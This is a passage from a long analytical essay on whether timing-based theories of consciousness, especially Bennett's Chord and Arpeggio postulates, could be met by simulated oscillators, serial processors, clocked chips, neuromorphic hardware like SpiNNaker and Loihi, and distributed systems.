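Two aligned inputs of length 1 still give 2, but two opposed ones now give 1. Suppose a group of units supplies a combined input of 3, and another unit supplies 1. If the two are in phase, the total is 4. If they are opposed, it is ½ × 2 + ½ × 4 = 3, the same as the group would have supplied alone. The weaker input has no effect when opposed, so the phases determine which connections affect the result, much as in communication through coherence.

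To test the idea, Reichert and Serre trained ordinary networks on simple images, such as crossing bars, and then converted the activations to complex numbers. They gave the input units random phases and ran one network for 100 rounds on each image. Units along the same bar often settled on the same phase, although phase had played no part in the training. But some bars shared a phase with each other, and the conversion didn't work reliably for every network. Reichert and Serre presented representative examples and didn't measure a success rate.

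In *Complex-Valued Autoencoders for Object Discovery*, Löwe, Lippe and colleagues (2022) built phase into the training of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Every pixel enters with a phase of 0, and the image passes through the layers once, with no time variable. Each layer can shift phases by learned amounts, and it combines its inputs by the same averaging as before. At the output, the pixels of one object share a phase, and different objects have phases almost as far apart as they can be.

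On images with two or three simple shapes, the groups matched the objects perfectly, scoring 1.00 on a scale where 0 is chance. With four shapes in each image, the score fell to 0.67. When the team used five kinds of shape but put only two in each image, the score was 0.97, so the drop came from the number of objects present at once. Shadlen and Movshon described a similar limit for brains, but the autoencoder has no jitter and no 25 ms cycle, so its limit must have a different cause.

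The phases in this network affect how strongly one layer drives the next, which is one way a running program differs from a file of recordings. When Löwe and colleagues removed the part of the formula that lets a layer weaken out-of-phase inputs, the score on two shapes fell from 1.00 to 0.07. A supporter of the receiver reading could point to this part of the computation as a receiver. The final sorting of pixels into objects is a weaker candidate, because the researchers used a separate clustering program and gave it the number of objects to find.

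Whether the inputs to this receiver coincide physically is a separate question. Löwe and colleagues proved that shifting all the input phases by the same angle shifts all the output phases by that angle and leaves the lengths unchanged. They explain this by analogy with time, since when a stimulus arrives should affect when the network processes it, but not how. In the computer, though, a 90° shift doesn't delay anything. Their program splits each arrow's complex number into a real part and an imaginary part and processes the two separately. An arrow at 0° is the pair (1, 0) and an arrow at 180° is (−1, 0), so opposed inputs cancel by ordinary addition, because 1 + (−1) = 0.

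### Synchrony without a stored phase

*Continuous Thought Machines* (Darlow, Regan and colleagues, 2025) presents a network from Sakana AI that uses synchronisation as its main internal representation but stores no phases. The network works through a series of internal ticks, 50 of them when it classifies a photograph, and its designers describe this process as "decoupled from external timing". At each tick, every neuron computes one number from its own recent inputs, using weights that no other neuron shares. The program scores the synchronisation between two neurons by multiplying their outputs at each tick and adding up the products.

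If neurons A and B both produce 1, 0, 1, 0 over four ticks, their score is 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 2, leaving aside a scaling factor. If neuron C produces 0, 1, 0, 1, its score with A is 0. The network uses scores like these to compute both its answer and where to look next in the image.

However, the score differs from what neuroscientists measure. A and C stay exactly half a cycle apart, so their phase-locking value would be 1, the highest possible, but they score 0 here. Two neurons that produce 1 at every tick would score 4 without any rhythm. The score depends on both how active the neurons are and when they are active, which the experiments on squinting cats and masked words tried to separate.

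The network can also learn to give older ticks less weight, which is why *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026) describes the score as an exponentially weighted dot product. Darlow and colleagues found meaningful weighting in only 3 of 8,196 neuron pairs when the network worked on photographs, compared with about 3% in a version trained to solve mazes.

Without the weighting, the score doesn't depend on the order of the ticks. If the program shuffled A's and B's outputs in the same way, to 1, 1, 0, 0, the products would still add up to 2. Hannagan (2026), in *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, confirmed this on the photograph model by feeding the neurons' outputs into the running score in random order. The final accuracy was 72% with or without the shuffling. Accuracy did depend on the mix of ticks, falling from 73% to 28% when Hannagan froze the neurons after the fourth tick and let the score go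 on accumulating.

These tests cover one trained model on one task, and the shuffling came after the neurons had produced their outputs in the normal order, with each tick building on earlier ones. Still, the final score depends only on which outputs share a tick, not on the order of the ticks. For the score, a tick is therefore a label, much like the "common label" in Crick and Koch's account of binding.

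### Machines in which the phase is physical

Engineers can also build the oscillators instead of calculating them. In a coupled-oscillator chip, each unit is a physical circuit whose voltage rises and falls, and the connections between circuits pull their rhythms together or push them apart. This physical interaction replaces the calculation of the Kuramoto rule, so no program evaluates a sine. Miyato and colleagues note that Kuramoto oscillators can solve certain combinatorial problems, with phases in place of the usual two-valued variables.

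If red and square were two circuits on such a chip, "in phase" and "peaking at the same time" would describe the same fact, as they do in a brain. But the chip would not satisfy every reading that requires physical timing. Suppose it oscillates at 1 megahertz, or a million cycles a second. Red and green, half a cycle apart, then peak half a microsecond apart. A reading that uses a fixed window of a few milliseconds would count them as simultaneous, even though their phases are physical. On the receiver reading, they can count as separate if the circuits they feed respond quickly enough.

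Physical phase can also be irrelevant, as a much older machine shows. In 1954 Eiichi Goto invented the parametron, a circuit that stores a bit as the phase of a physical oscillation. An outside signal drives the circuit at twice its oscillation frequency. The drive therefore repeats every half cycle of the circuit's oscillation, so the circuit can settle into either of two phases 180° apart, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. The University of Tokyo's PC-1 computer, completed in 1958, used 4,200 parametrons for its arithmetic and control circuits.

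Imagine running the Kuramoto rule on such a machine. To keep the example short, let it write phases with four bits, in steps of 22.5°:

| Stored phase | Bits |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0000 |
| 157.5° | 0111 |
| 180° | 1000 |

The stored phases 157.5° and 180° are one step apart, but they differ in all four bits. While both numbers are in the arithmetic circuits, every parametron for one therefore oscillates in opposition to its counterpart for the other. The stored phases 0° and 180° are as far apart as phases can be, yet three of their four parametrons oscillate in step. The machine's physical oscillations are precisely locked, but they don't follow the phases of the modelled units, and the same kinds of oscillation would occur if the machine were computing a table of logarithms.

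A theory that requires physical synchrony has to require it between the oscillations that stand for red and square, not just anywhere in the hardware.

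## Does it matter that a processor updates units one after another?

Serial updating affects the arithmetic only if a program lets new values mix with old ones. In a Kuramoto network, each unit's new phase depends on the old phases of the others, so a program that updates the units one at a time has to keep the old phases until it has finished. Programs usually do this by double buffering, which means keeping two lists of phases, reading only from one and writing only to the other. After updating the last unit, the program swaps the lists' roles.

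In the earlier example, two units started at 0 and 1.5708 radians. With two buffers, the program writes 0.1 for the first unit but still reads the original 0 when it computes 1.4708 for the second. Two processors working side by side would produce exactly the same numbers, and the order of the units makes no difference. If the program overwrites the first phase instead, the second unit responds to 0.1:

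1.5708 + 0.1 × sin(0.1 − 1.5708) = 1.4713

The error is about 0.03°, but such errors add up. After many steps, the overwritten pair settles at about 46.4° instead of 45°, or at about 43.6° if the program updates the second unit first.

The two units still align, but in other networks overwriting changes the outcome. Suppose two units start at 0 and 1, and each copies the other's value. With two buffers, they swap values forever. With overwriting, the first unit becomes 1, the second copies that 1, and both stay at 1.

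If a program buffers its updates properly, the stored numbers are the same whether one processor computes them in turn or many compute them together. Serial execution is therefore irrelevant on the stored-phase reading. Michael Timothy Bennett, however, argues that serial execution could determine whether a machine is conscious.

### The Temporal Gap

In *How to Build Conscious Machines*, Bennett (2025) named the problem the Temporal Gap, and his 2026 papers develop it into a mathematical argument. He describes a system as going through a series of physical states. Each change of state begins a new step of what he calls objective time, and two events are simultaneous if they fall in the same step. An ingredient of experience is a condition that holds in some states but not others, such as "the red unit is active". A moment of experience is a conjunction of ingredients, and a window is a run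 of consecutive steps. Co-instantiation requires every ingredient to hold at a single step in the window. Bennett calls the weaker condition, that each ingredient holds at some step in the window, ingredient-wise occurrence. As his three-state example showed, a system can meet the weaker condition without the stronger one, even when the ingredients are compatible.

Chord requires co-instantiation for experience. Arpeggio, stated in full, says that every ingredient must occur somewhere in the window and that at least some experienced moments are never co-instantiated. The second claim contradicts Chord, which is why Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, insist that Arpeggio is not a weaker version of Chord. When Bennett calls Arpeggio "strictly weaker" in *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, he means only the first claim.

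To apply this to hardware, Bennett models a machine as a set of contributors. Each state lists the active contributors and, separately, the data the machine holds. The concurrency capacity *c* is the largest number of contributors that can be active at one step. If an experience needs *n* contributors to be active together and *c* is less than *n*, co-instantiation is impossible, however long the window, because no step can have all *n* active. Each contributor can still take a turn, so ingredient-wise occurrence can hold.

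In this model, a single-threaded processor has a capacity of 1. When it updates red, square, green and circle in turn, no two are ever active together. Under Chord, it can have no experience that needs two or more simultaneous contributors, so it could not experience even the red square. Under Arpeggio, it remains a candidate. A machine with a capacity of at least *n* can meet either timing condition if it activates the contributors together.

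Bennett extends the verdict to language models that run in data centres. These models compute in sequence or in stages, and the hardware updates only a fraction of their values at any one clock step. He concludes that their capacity "may be far below" what a conscious moment needs, in which case they would have no unified experience under Chord. This conclusion is conditional because he does not estimate the capacity of a data centre or the number of contributors a moment would require. He applies the same reasoning to the Conscious Turing Machine, a design by Lenore and Manuel Blum that broadcasts information to all its parts. It would need new hardware for synchronous broadcast under Chord but not under Arpeggio.

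### Exchange within the window

Two distant neurons could be in the required states at the same instant by pure coincidence, and Bennett doesn't think this would unite them. In *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* he therefore adds a requirement to Chord. The places in the system that carry the ingredients must also influence each other, in both directions, before the window closes. This limits how large a conscious system can be:

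1. The window lasts θ. If a round trip has to fit into it, at least one of the two directions takes no more than θ/2.
2. Signals travel no faster than *v*, so two places that exchange signals directly can be at most *v*θ/2 apart.
3. If the two most distant places are *h* such hops apart, the whole system is at most *h* × *v*θ/2 across.

With κ = *h*/2, the limit on the diameter *D* is

D ≤ κvθ

If every place exchanges signals directly with every other, *h* is 1 and κ is ½. If they all communicate through a central hub, *h* is 2 and κ is 1. For a window of 20 ms and signals travelling at 10 metres per second, *v*θ is 0.2 m, so the largest possible system is 20 cm across with a hub and 10 cm without one. Bennett takes a human brain to be about 15 cm across, so it would fit only with a hub. With a window of 50 ms, it would fit either way.

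The formula limits a system's size only after someone has decided which places must exchange signals directly. In a chain of 101 places, each linked only to its neighbours, κ is 50, and the same 20 ms window allows a system 10 metres long. A signal would take a second to travel from one end to the other. A theorist who wants the two ends to influence each other within one moment has to add that requirement.

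Bennett also simulated message-passing among 10 to 80 sites with random delays. The share of successful windows fell to half at 83% to 100% of the predicted maximum size, so modest delays barely change the limit. However, he counted a window as successful only if every required round trip finished in time, so the simulation can't show that experience needs the exchange.

He applies the bound to several cases. A brain implant with a 10 ms round trip to a nearby computer could narrowly fall within the same moment as the brain. A group of people in conversation could not form one mind, since speaking and understanding take far too long. A data centre easily meets the bound, because light in optical fibre covers about 4,000 km in 20 ms, so co-instantiation is the only remaining obstacle.

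An ant colony fails to meet the bound if its ingredients are as brief as neural events. Bennett puts the ratio *D*/(*v*θ) for a 10-metre colony at about a thousand, but his own figures of 1 centimetre per second for signal speed and 1 ms for the window give about a million, which makes the failure clearer. If the ingredients are instead things like scent trails, which last for hours, the colony can meet the bound, and Bennett relies on the other requirements of his theory to cast doubt on whether it is conscious.

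### What Bennett proves

Bennett proves that the two conditions differ, that a limited capacity can make them diverge, and that the size limit follows from his assumptions about exchange. He does not prove that experience requires any of this. He says that the algebra does not determine which postulate is true, and he adopts Chord as a working hypothesis that evidence could overturn. He also assumes that a moment of experience is a conjunction of separate ingredients, and the conclusion about serial machines depends on the further assumption that some of these ingredients are contributors in action.

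What counts as a contributor is uncertain even for a simple processor. Bennett acknowledges that real machines are not perfectly sequential at the physical level. When a processor adds two 64-bit numbers, many small circuits work at once. If each circuit is a contributor, a single-threaded processor has a capacity well above 1.

If each contributor is instead the update of a whole unit, the capacity can depend on a minor detail of the software. Many processors have instructions that apply one operation to several numbers at once, so a single thread can advance the phases of red and square together. Whether a program uses these instructions may depend on a setting in the compiler, which translates the program for the machine. Under Chord, changing that setting could remove an obstacle to experiencing a red square, even though the resulting phases can be identical either way. Bennett could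 accept this, since he holds that hardware matters, but he would have to explain why such a small change matters so much.

### A value held or a contributor acting

Even a strictly serial machine has all its phases in memory at once. While the processor updates the unit for green, the bit patterns for red and square remain in their memory cells as physical voltages or charges. If the ingredients are "red has a stored phase of 0°" and "square has a stored phase of 0°", both hold at the same instant, so the machine achieves co-instantiation.

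Bennett's own work supports this objection. He proves that ingredient-wise occurrence guarantees co-instantiation if every ingredient, once true, stays true until the window ends, because all the others are still true when the last one becomes true. Bennett describes this persistence as a demanding condition that a physical system must actively satisfy. Computer memory is designed to satisfy it, since it holds a value until the program changes it.

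Double buffering makes the point stronger. If a program overwrites phases as it goes, then halfway through a round of updates the memory contains new phases for red and square alongside old ones for green and circle, a mixture that doesn't belong to any single simulated time. With two buffers, the program reads from one list and writes to the other, so at every physical instant the memory holds a complete list of all four phases at one simulated time.

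Bennett reaches the opposite conclusion because his model separates active contributors from data, and only the contributors can be ingredients in his capacity theorem. A phase stored in memory is data, so it doesn't count. Bennett builds this exclusion into the model from the start, so the theorem doesn't justify it.

Bennett is less strict when he writes about brains. In *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness*, he requires an ingredient to be a property of the physical state and not just an internal label. He lists membrane potentials, the voltages that neurons maintain both between and during spikes, among the ingredients of a human moment. If a neuron's voltage can be an ingredient, it is hard to see why the voltage in a memory cell could not. The cell's voltage is also a property of the physical state, although the fact that it stands for red may be only a label.

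Describing the machine at the level of its hardware doesn't help either. According to another of Bennett's theorems, a high-level statement and its low-level translation are true in exactly the same physical states. If "red and square have equal stored phases" is true at some instant, so is its translation into facts about circuits. The verdict therefore depends on whether the statement describing the experience is about values or about activity.

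Perrier and Bennett adopt something close to the first option when they study language-model agents, which combine a language model with instructions, memory and tools. They ask whether the ingredients of an agent's identity, such as its name, its role and a privacy rule, are present when it acts. They call an ingredient active if it is present in the current state in a way that can affect the model's next run. Suppose an agent's name is active at one step, its role at the next and the privacy rule at a third. The agent can answer a question about each, but it never uses all three in one decision. If all three are in the text the model is processing, they are co-instantiated.

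The hardware processes that text in a huge number of smaller operations, but Perrier and Bennett don't count these as separate steps. Their steps are model runs, tool calls and changes to memory, so on their definition a serial machine can co-instantiate several ingredients. This doesn't contradict Bennett's conclusion about serial machines, because Perrier and Bennett are measuring identity and don't claim that an agent with all its ingredients in view is conscious.

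A defender of Chord can reply that values in memory do not affect one another. Two coupled neurons send each other signals, whereas the patterns for red and square just stay in memory until the processor fetches them. Both values might hold at the same time, but so can the states of two unconnected neurons, and Bennett introduced causal exchange to rule out such cases.

Bennett's definition, though, allows influence to pass in one direction and then the other. It requires a round trip within the window. The Kuramoto program provides one because it uses square's phase to update red and red's phase to update square. If a round of updates takes a microsecond, 20,000 rounds fit into a 20 ms window. The influence can pass through the processor because Bennett also allows exchange through a hub. If stored values can be ingredients, a double-buffered program on a single thread meets both of Chord's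 requirements.

Bennett could still appeal to the stronger requirement at the end of the symposium paper, that each ingredient acts on the others simultaneously. Many cells in a brain do send and receive signals at the same time, while a serial processor makes one transfer after another. But signals between brain areas take milliseconds to arrive, so at any instant the red cells and the distant square cells are each responding to what the other group did earlier. A defender of Chord who accepts this delay in a brain has to explain why many overlapping signals can unite a moment when a rapid series of single transfers cannot.

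### Joint truth or coordination?

Bennett's reasons for preferring Chord come partly from neuroscience. One is an experiment in which Melloni's team found more phase locking between brain areas when people saw a word. But phase locking can be just as strong when one area lags another by a constant amount as when there is no lag.

Another is a 2005 study by Marcello Massimini and colleagues, who stimulated the cortex with magnetic pulses from outside the head and recorded the response with scalp electrodes. According to Bennett, the response during non-REM sleep (sleep without rapid eye movements) was strong near the stimulated spot but did not spread. He infers that the areas of a sleeping brain can each respond in isolation but no longer respond together.

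He also cites the perturbational complexity index, which Casali and colleagues introduced in 2013. The index measures how widely the response to a pulse spreads through the brain's connected regions while still differing from one region to another. It tracks the level of consciousness across waking, sleep, anaesthesia and disorders of consciousness.

Both findings concern the spread of activity, and spreading takes time. A pulse could activate one area, which activates a second and then a third, with each area returning to rest before the next responds. The three responses would then never be present together, which in Bennett's terms is an arpeggio. The sleep study shows that areas lose influence over each other when consciousness fades. That supports his requirement for causal exchange much better than it supports co-instantiation.

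Bennett compares coordinated activity across the system with ingredients that merely occur somewhere in the window, and the evidence favours coordination. But there is an intermediate position, on which the ingredients must influence each other within the window and in the right order, without ever all being present at once. A serial machine could meet this condition. The receiver reading is closely related, since a receiving cell can combine the spike for red with the spike for square after the red spike has ended, as long as some of the red spike's effect on the cell's voltage remains. Nothing in the three sets of findings favours Chord over this intermediate position. Bennett calls the neuroscientific support tentative.

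### Does Arpeggio make everything conscious?

Bennett also objects that Arpeggio is too permissive, because almost any system satisfies it given a long enough window and a free choice of ingredients. His examples are a river, a weather system, a galaxy and a sufficiently old rock. He concludes that without further constraints Arpeggio collapses into panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere.

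His own theory also requires a conscious system to distinguish the changes it causes from those that happen anyway, which a river or a rock doesn't do. And Arpeggio states only a necessary condition, so a rock could meet it without being conscious.

Chord also fails to exclude the rock if the choice of ingredients is free. Suppose the ingredients are that one end is rough, the middle is grey and the other end is cold. All three may hold together for hours, which satisfies co-instantiation. Vibrations travel through rock at roughly 3,000 metres per second, so they can make a round trip across a boulder 30 metres wide within 20 ms, which satisfies the limit on size. Chord does exclude a galaxy for any short window, as well as systems whose ingredients come and go in turn. But only a restriction on the ingredients, or a requirement such as Bennett's about self-caused change, excludes rocks,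 and an advocate of Arpeggio can adopt the same restriction.

Nobody else appears to have published a reply to Bennett. His symposium paper came out in May 2026, and *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Sciety, a website that collects public evaluations of preprints, had no discussion of the preprint in April 2026. The closest independent work he cites is a 2026 paper by Jonathon Sendall on event horizons and consciousness, which proposes a similar persistence condition with the speed of light as the limit.

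### Serial updates within a millisecond

SpiNNaker, a machine that Steve Furber's group at the University of Manchester built to simulate spiking neurons, combines serial updating with timing close to a brain's. It has about a million small processor cores, and each core can simulate a few hundred neurons. In its standard mode, each core starts a new tick every millisecond, and simulated time advances by a millisecond as well, so the simulation keeps pace with the world outside. During each tick a core does the following:

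1. It updates its neurons one after another.
2. For every neuron that spikes, it sends a small message to the cores that simulate the receiving neurons.
3. It collects incoming messages and saves their effects for a later tick, which depends on the delay assigned to each connection.

Suppose red and square are among 250 neurons on one core, which spreads its updates evenly over a 1-millisecond tick, so each takes 4 microseconds. If the core updates red first and square last, the two updates are nearly a millisecond apart, and the core never works on both at once. But if both neurons spike in the same tick and their connections have equal delays, their effects reach a receiving neuron in the same later tick, and its voltage is the same whichever one the core updated first.

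Green and circle spike 12 or 13 ticks later, because half a 40 Hz cycle is 12.5 ms. Those ticks also take 12 or 13 ms of physical time, so a fixed 5 ms window groups red with square and separates them from green and circle. The same window failed to separate the objects on the fast processor described earlier, which updated all four units within a microsecond. Both processors work serially, so the difference comes from how simulated time relates to physical time. On SpiNNaker, the receiver reading gives the same grouping if an operation on stored numbers can count as receiving inputs together.

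Chord gives no single answer for this machine. If a contributor counts as active only while a core is updating it, red and square are never active together, though they could be if the simulation placed them on different cores. If a contributor counts as active throughout any tick in which it spikes, red and square are active together. The second description is closer to how neuroscientists treat real spikes, which can count as synchronous when they start a few milliseconds apart.

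Bennett's framework allows both descriptions. A higher-level moment can span many steps of objective time as long as nothing changes at the higher level, so a whole tick can be one moment. Chord, however, applies to the base layer. Bennett writes in his thesis that there is no way to know where the stack of layers ends, and *Spacetime Bounds on Consciousness* places the physical description at "the resolution where the ingredients live". For neurons, he suggests, this could be the pattern of spikes, voltages and synaptic states. On SpiNNaker, red and square coincide at a resolution of one millisecond but not at a resolution of microseconds. A defender of Chord who chooses the finer resolution for the chip needs a reason that doesn't already assume the chip isn't conscious.

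## Does a chip's shared clock supply the simultaneity these theories want?

Most digital chips divide time into steps far shorter than SpiNNaker's millisecond. A clock signal tells the chip's parts when to store their new values, so they all do so together at each tick. This looks like the physical simultaneity that a timing-based theory requires.

### What the clock does

A clocked circuit consists of registers, which hold bits, and logic, which computes new bits from them. The wires in the logic settle at different times. With the four-bit phases from the parametron example, suppose a simple adder advances green from 157.5° (0111) to 180° (1000). The adder works out the carries one at a time, so its output passes through 0110 (135°), 0100 (90°) and 0000 (0°) before reaching 1000. If a register copied the output too early, green could end up with red's phase.

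The clock prevents this, because a register copies its input only at a tick. Designers make the time between ticks, *T*, long enough for the slowest signal to settle:

T ≥ t_logic + t_setup + t_skew + t_jitter

Here t_logic is the time the logic takes, and t_setup is how long a register's input must be steady before the tick. Skew is the difference in when the same tick reaches two registers. Jitter is how much the timing of ticks varies from one cycle to the next.

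*The clock distribution of the Power4 microprocessor* describes an IBM chip from the early 2000s whose 1.5 GHz clock ticked every 667 picoseconds (ps, trillionths of a second) and reached 15,200 points with a skew of 20 ps and a jitter of 35 ps. Lenzen (2025), in *Gradient Clock Synchronization with Practically Constant Local Skew*, estimates that neighbouring parts of modern chips can tolerate a skew of tens of picoseconds at most. The 1 to 5 ms between near-coincident spikes in a brain is 50 to 250 million times the Power4's skew.

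The difference is much smaller relative to each system's own cycle. On the Power4, skew and jitter together are about 30° of a clock cycle, compared with 14° to 72° of a 40 Hz cycle for the spikes. In both systems, how close the timing must be depends on the receiving parts. *Reversing the Clock* (2026) reconstructs the clock network of a real chip and estimates that a tick reaches some registers 8.77 nanoseconds later than others, though one section is balanced to within 0.21 nanoseconds. Whether 8.77 nanoseconds is too much depends on the clock period and the slowest paths between registers.

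### A tick that reaches everything

Suppose the phases of red, square, green and circle are in four registers on the Power4. Every tick reaches all four within 20 ps of each other. If the colours swap, so that the square is green and the circle is red, the ticks arrive as before, so their timing can't be used to tell which features belong together. A window wider than the skew groups all four registers together, and a narrower one groups them by when the clock signal reaches them, regardless of which features belong to the same object.

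If bare physical synchrony were enough for consciousness, every clocked chip would have it, including the one in a pocket calculator. The neuroscientists' theories don't imply this. Engel's group valued synchrony because it made some cells stand out from others, and in the experiment with Mooney faces, synchrony changed with what people saw. These theories need selective synchrony, in which the events that coincide depend on what the system represents, and their coincidence affects what the system does next.

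An engineer could try to build selective synchrony into the clock. Bund, Függer and Medina (2023), in *PALS*, mention designs in which a circuit switches to a clock signal shifted by half a period when two parts of a chip might exchange data at a bad moment. In principle, a chip could use such a shift to pair colours with shapes by physical timing. It would clock green and circle half a period after red and square, and reassign the registers whenever the colours swapped.

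However, ordinary logic would ignore the half-period shift. The result of an addition doesn't depend on exactly when the two numbers arrived, as long as both settled before the tick. Designers use a clock to make small timing differences irrelevant, whereas the temporal binding hypothesis requires them to matter. The engineer would also have to add circuits that responded to the shift.

### Could the clock unify a moment?

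A defender could give up on binding and argue that the clock unites everything in a conscious moment, which is closer to what Varela and Thompson wanted from synchrony. In Pruss's version of this idea, one part of a computer represents red and another represents middle C, both in whatever way consciousness requires. Perceiving them at the same time consists in a signal from one tick reaching both parts. The signal can arrive at different physical times, since it takes longer to reach a part further from the clock. The tick is the same whatever the parts represent, which is an advantage for this proposal because a moment includes everything the subject experiences.

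But the tick also doesn't mark where one subject ends and another begins. Suppose a chip simulates two people, one of whom sees red while the other hears middle C. The same tick reaches both representations, so the proposal implies that they belong to one experience. If a single simulated person is spread over two clock domains, areas with their own clocks, the proposal implies that there are two subjects. Bund and colleagues report that fully synchronous chips are rare in practice and that current designs contain many clock domains. A defender could count only representations that belong to the same simulated person, but then something other than the clock would determine what belongs together.

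The clock also influences the registers without being influenced by them. It makes the representations of red and middle C change in step, but it carries nothing between them. Bennett's condition of causal exchange would therefore rule out unity based on the clock alone. The two representations can influence each other through the logic, usually over several ticks, but then that exchange is a better candidate than the tick for what unites them.

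Pruss concedes that the solution would be a Pyrrhic victory for materialists if the brain had no similar system, and he doubts that it has one. The nearest candidate is perhaps the gamma rhythm, whose shared 25 ms cycle could mark the moment while different phases within the cycle distinguished the objects. A chip's clock can't do both, because ordinary logic discards timing differences within a cycle.

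### Is a clock step a real unit of time?

A tick is a physical event with physical effects, not merely a convention. But when we say that two registers have certain values "at the same time", we usually mean at the same tick. *Digital and analog states, consciousness and clock skew* (Pruss, 2020) uses this to raise a puzzle about when a conscious computer would be conscious.

In one common type of 3.3-volt circuit, a voltage below 0.8 volts counts as 0 and a voltage above 2.0 volts counts as 1. Anything in between is undefined, and a voltage changing from one value to the other has to pass through that range. The computer therefore has a well-defined software state only some of the time. Because of skew, one component may already be changing when the tick reaches another, so Pruss suggests there might be no physical instant at which the whole software state is defined. The computer's consciousness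 would then run in "software time", and it would make no sense to ask whether the computer is conscious now.

Pruss says he doesn't know whether this happens in practice. The Power4's figures suggest that it need not. If a register's output takes 60 ps to change after a tick (an assumed value), all the registers have settled 80 ps after the tick reaches the first of them. They stay settled until the next tick, so after allowing for jitter, all of them hold definite values at once for about 550 of the 667 ps. Registers fail to share such an interval only when the skew plus the time they take to change is as long as the clock period.

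In a large enough grid of separately clocked areas, the clocks at opposite ends could be more than a cycle apart while every pair of neighbours worked together correctly. Bund and colleagues simulated a 2 GHz design in which each area adjusts its clock to its neighbours'. They derived a worst-case difference of 20 ps between neighbours in a 32 by 32 grid, but the bound on the difference between any two areas grows in proportion to the size of the network.

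On an ordinary chip, then, skew doesn't prevent stored phases from being co-instantiated. Perrier and Bennett require this to happen at an "objective step". A clock cycle spans more than one such step, because the adder alone goes through several physical changes before it settles, but at least one step falls within the settled part of each cycle.

An older post, *When would a computer feel pain?* (Pruss, 2015), shows why this may not be enough. It describes a computer made of gears that move briefly at each tick and then stay still. If the computer felt pain while the gears were still, a broken clock would leave it in pain forever, which Pruss finds incredible. If it felt pain only while the gears moved, gears that moved instantaneously would give it pains that took no time. The instant reading faces a similar difficulty, because the stored values are most clearly present together when the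 registers are not changing. Unlike the gears, the logic in a fast electronic chip may be settling for most of the cycle, but that activity doesn't make the stored values coincide.

Pruss has also compared clocked computation with subjective time. Someone who writes a program in machine instructions can treat all the logic between two ticks as instantaneous, while an engineer who configures the circuits has to account for the time it takes. The computer therefore has a precise series of steps that corresponds only vaguely to physical time, and a materialist might say the same of the mind. This comparison explains how there could be a mental "now" without an exact physical instant, but it gives no reason to choose clock steps over the longer steps of the program.

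A clock tick is much shorter than a step of simulated time. If a 1.5 GHz processor takes a microsecond to update the four units, its clock ticks 1,500 times during one simulated step. Two registers that store their values at the same tick may contain red's new phase and the address of the next instruction.

### Chips without a global clock

Some chips have no global clock. *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi* (Davies, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes an Intel research chip that simulates up to 131,072 spiking neurons on 128 cores. Its neuron circuits are asynchronous and pass data along by handshaking, in which neighbouring stages signal each other when data is ready and when it has arrived, so each operation can take as long as it needs.

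The simulated neurons must still share a time step. Within each step, the cores update their neurons and send spike messages much as SpiNNaker's do. According to a talk by Davies (2018), the cores then exchange barrier messages to ensure that the spikes have been delivered before the next step begins. They advance when this exchange is complete.

The barrier messages spread across the chip as a wave, so the cores need not begin a step at the same instant. Users often hold the chip to one step per millisecond, but it can also run as fast as its workload allows, and then steps vary in physical length. For the later Loihi 2, Intel's *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2* gives a minimum step time of under 200 nanoseconds. If each step represents 1 ms, red and green spike 12 or 13 steps apart, or about 2.5 microseconds at 200 nanoseconds per step.

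Davies and colleagues compare the barrier to the feedback that synchronises brain regions, although they call their version "comparatively brute force". The barrier is a better candidate than a clock for unifying a moment, because the cores influence one another through it. But it doesn't distinguish red from green, because its messages regulate when the cores may continue, while the grouping of features depends on which neurons spike in the same step.

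Spiking networks may not need all their synchronization barriers if their training allows for it. Many programs finish one layer of a network before starting the next. *Overcoming the Limitations of Layer Synchronization in Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) instead proposes training networks for the order in which an asynchronous chip will run their neurons. The trained networks could be more accurate under asynchronous processing than under the conventional layer-by-layer method, while also saving time and energy.

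### When only "happened before" is defined

Computers that communicate over a network can go further and do without a common step. In 1978, Lamport, in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, showed how to order their events without physical clocks. One event happened before another if any of these conditions holds:

- both occur in the same process, and the first comes earlier in it;
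- the first is the sending of a message, and the second is its receipt;
- a chain of such relations leads from the first to the second.

Two events are concurrent if neither happened before the other. Lamport notes that this ordering resembles the one in special relativity, except that the ordering in relativity depends on messages that could be sent, while his depends only on messages actually sent. He also points out that a single computer can count as a distributed system, with its processor and memory as separate processes.

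Two events are concurrent if neither could have affected the other, but they need not be simultaneous. Suppose one computer updates red twice, first at *r*₁ and then at *r*₂, and another updates green once, at *g*, without any messages between them. Then *g* is concurrent with both *r*₁ and *r*₂. If concurrent events were simultaneous, *r*₁ and *r*₂ would both be simultaneous with *g*, and so with each other, even though *r*₁ happened before *r*₂. Concurrency is also nearly the opposite of the coordination that timing-based theories require, because concurrent events cannot have influenced each other.

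Lamport's logical clocks assign numbers to the events. Each process keeps a counter, advances it between events and attaches its value to every message. A process that receives a message raises its own counter, if necessary, above the attached number. So if one event happened before another, it has a lower number. But two events with the same number may be an hour apart, and different choices of counters can put concurrent events in different orders, because the events themselves determine only the "happened before" relation.

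A network of this kind could run the Kuramoto rule correctly, with each computer holding one unit and waiting for the other units' phases from the current step before computing its next phase. This ordering would not determine whether the updates for red and square happened within 5 ms of each other. To check that, the computers would need physical clocks, and Lenzen notes that the usual method of synchronising clocks over the internet has worst-case errors of tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

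The receiver reading can still apply, because red's and square's messages can jointly affect a later event on a third computer even if they arrive at different times. But green's message may also have arrived by then. To combine red with square and leave out green, the third computer has to compare the step numbers or phases in the messages, so which messages it combines depends on stored numbers and not on physical simultaneity.

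## What happens when simulated time is slowed, batched or computed out of order?

A program that simulates neurons can take a microsecond or an hour to compute one step of simulated time. Its real-time factor is the physical time it takes to run divided by the simulated time it covers. SpiNNaker has a factor of 1 in its standard mode. At a factor of 32, a 25 ms cycle takes 800 ms, and two spikes 5 ms apart in the simulation occur 160 ms apart in the machine.

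### Slower and faster than life

A 32-fold slowdown is realistic. In 2025 a team led from the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japan's University of Electro-Communications simulated a whole mouse cortex on the supercomputer Fugaku. The model had almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the university's announcement, *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025). One second of activity took about 32 seconds to compute, though this figure comes from a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025), not the announcement.

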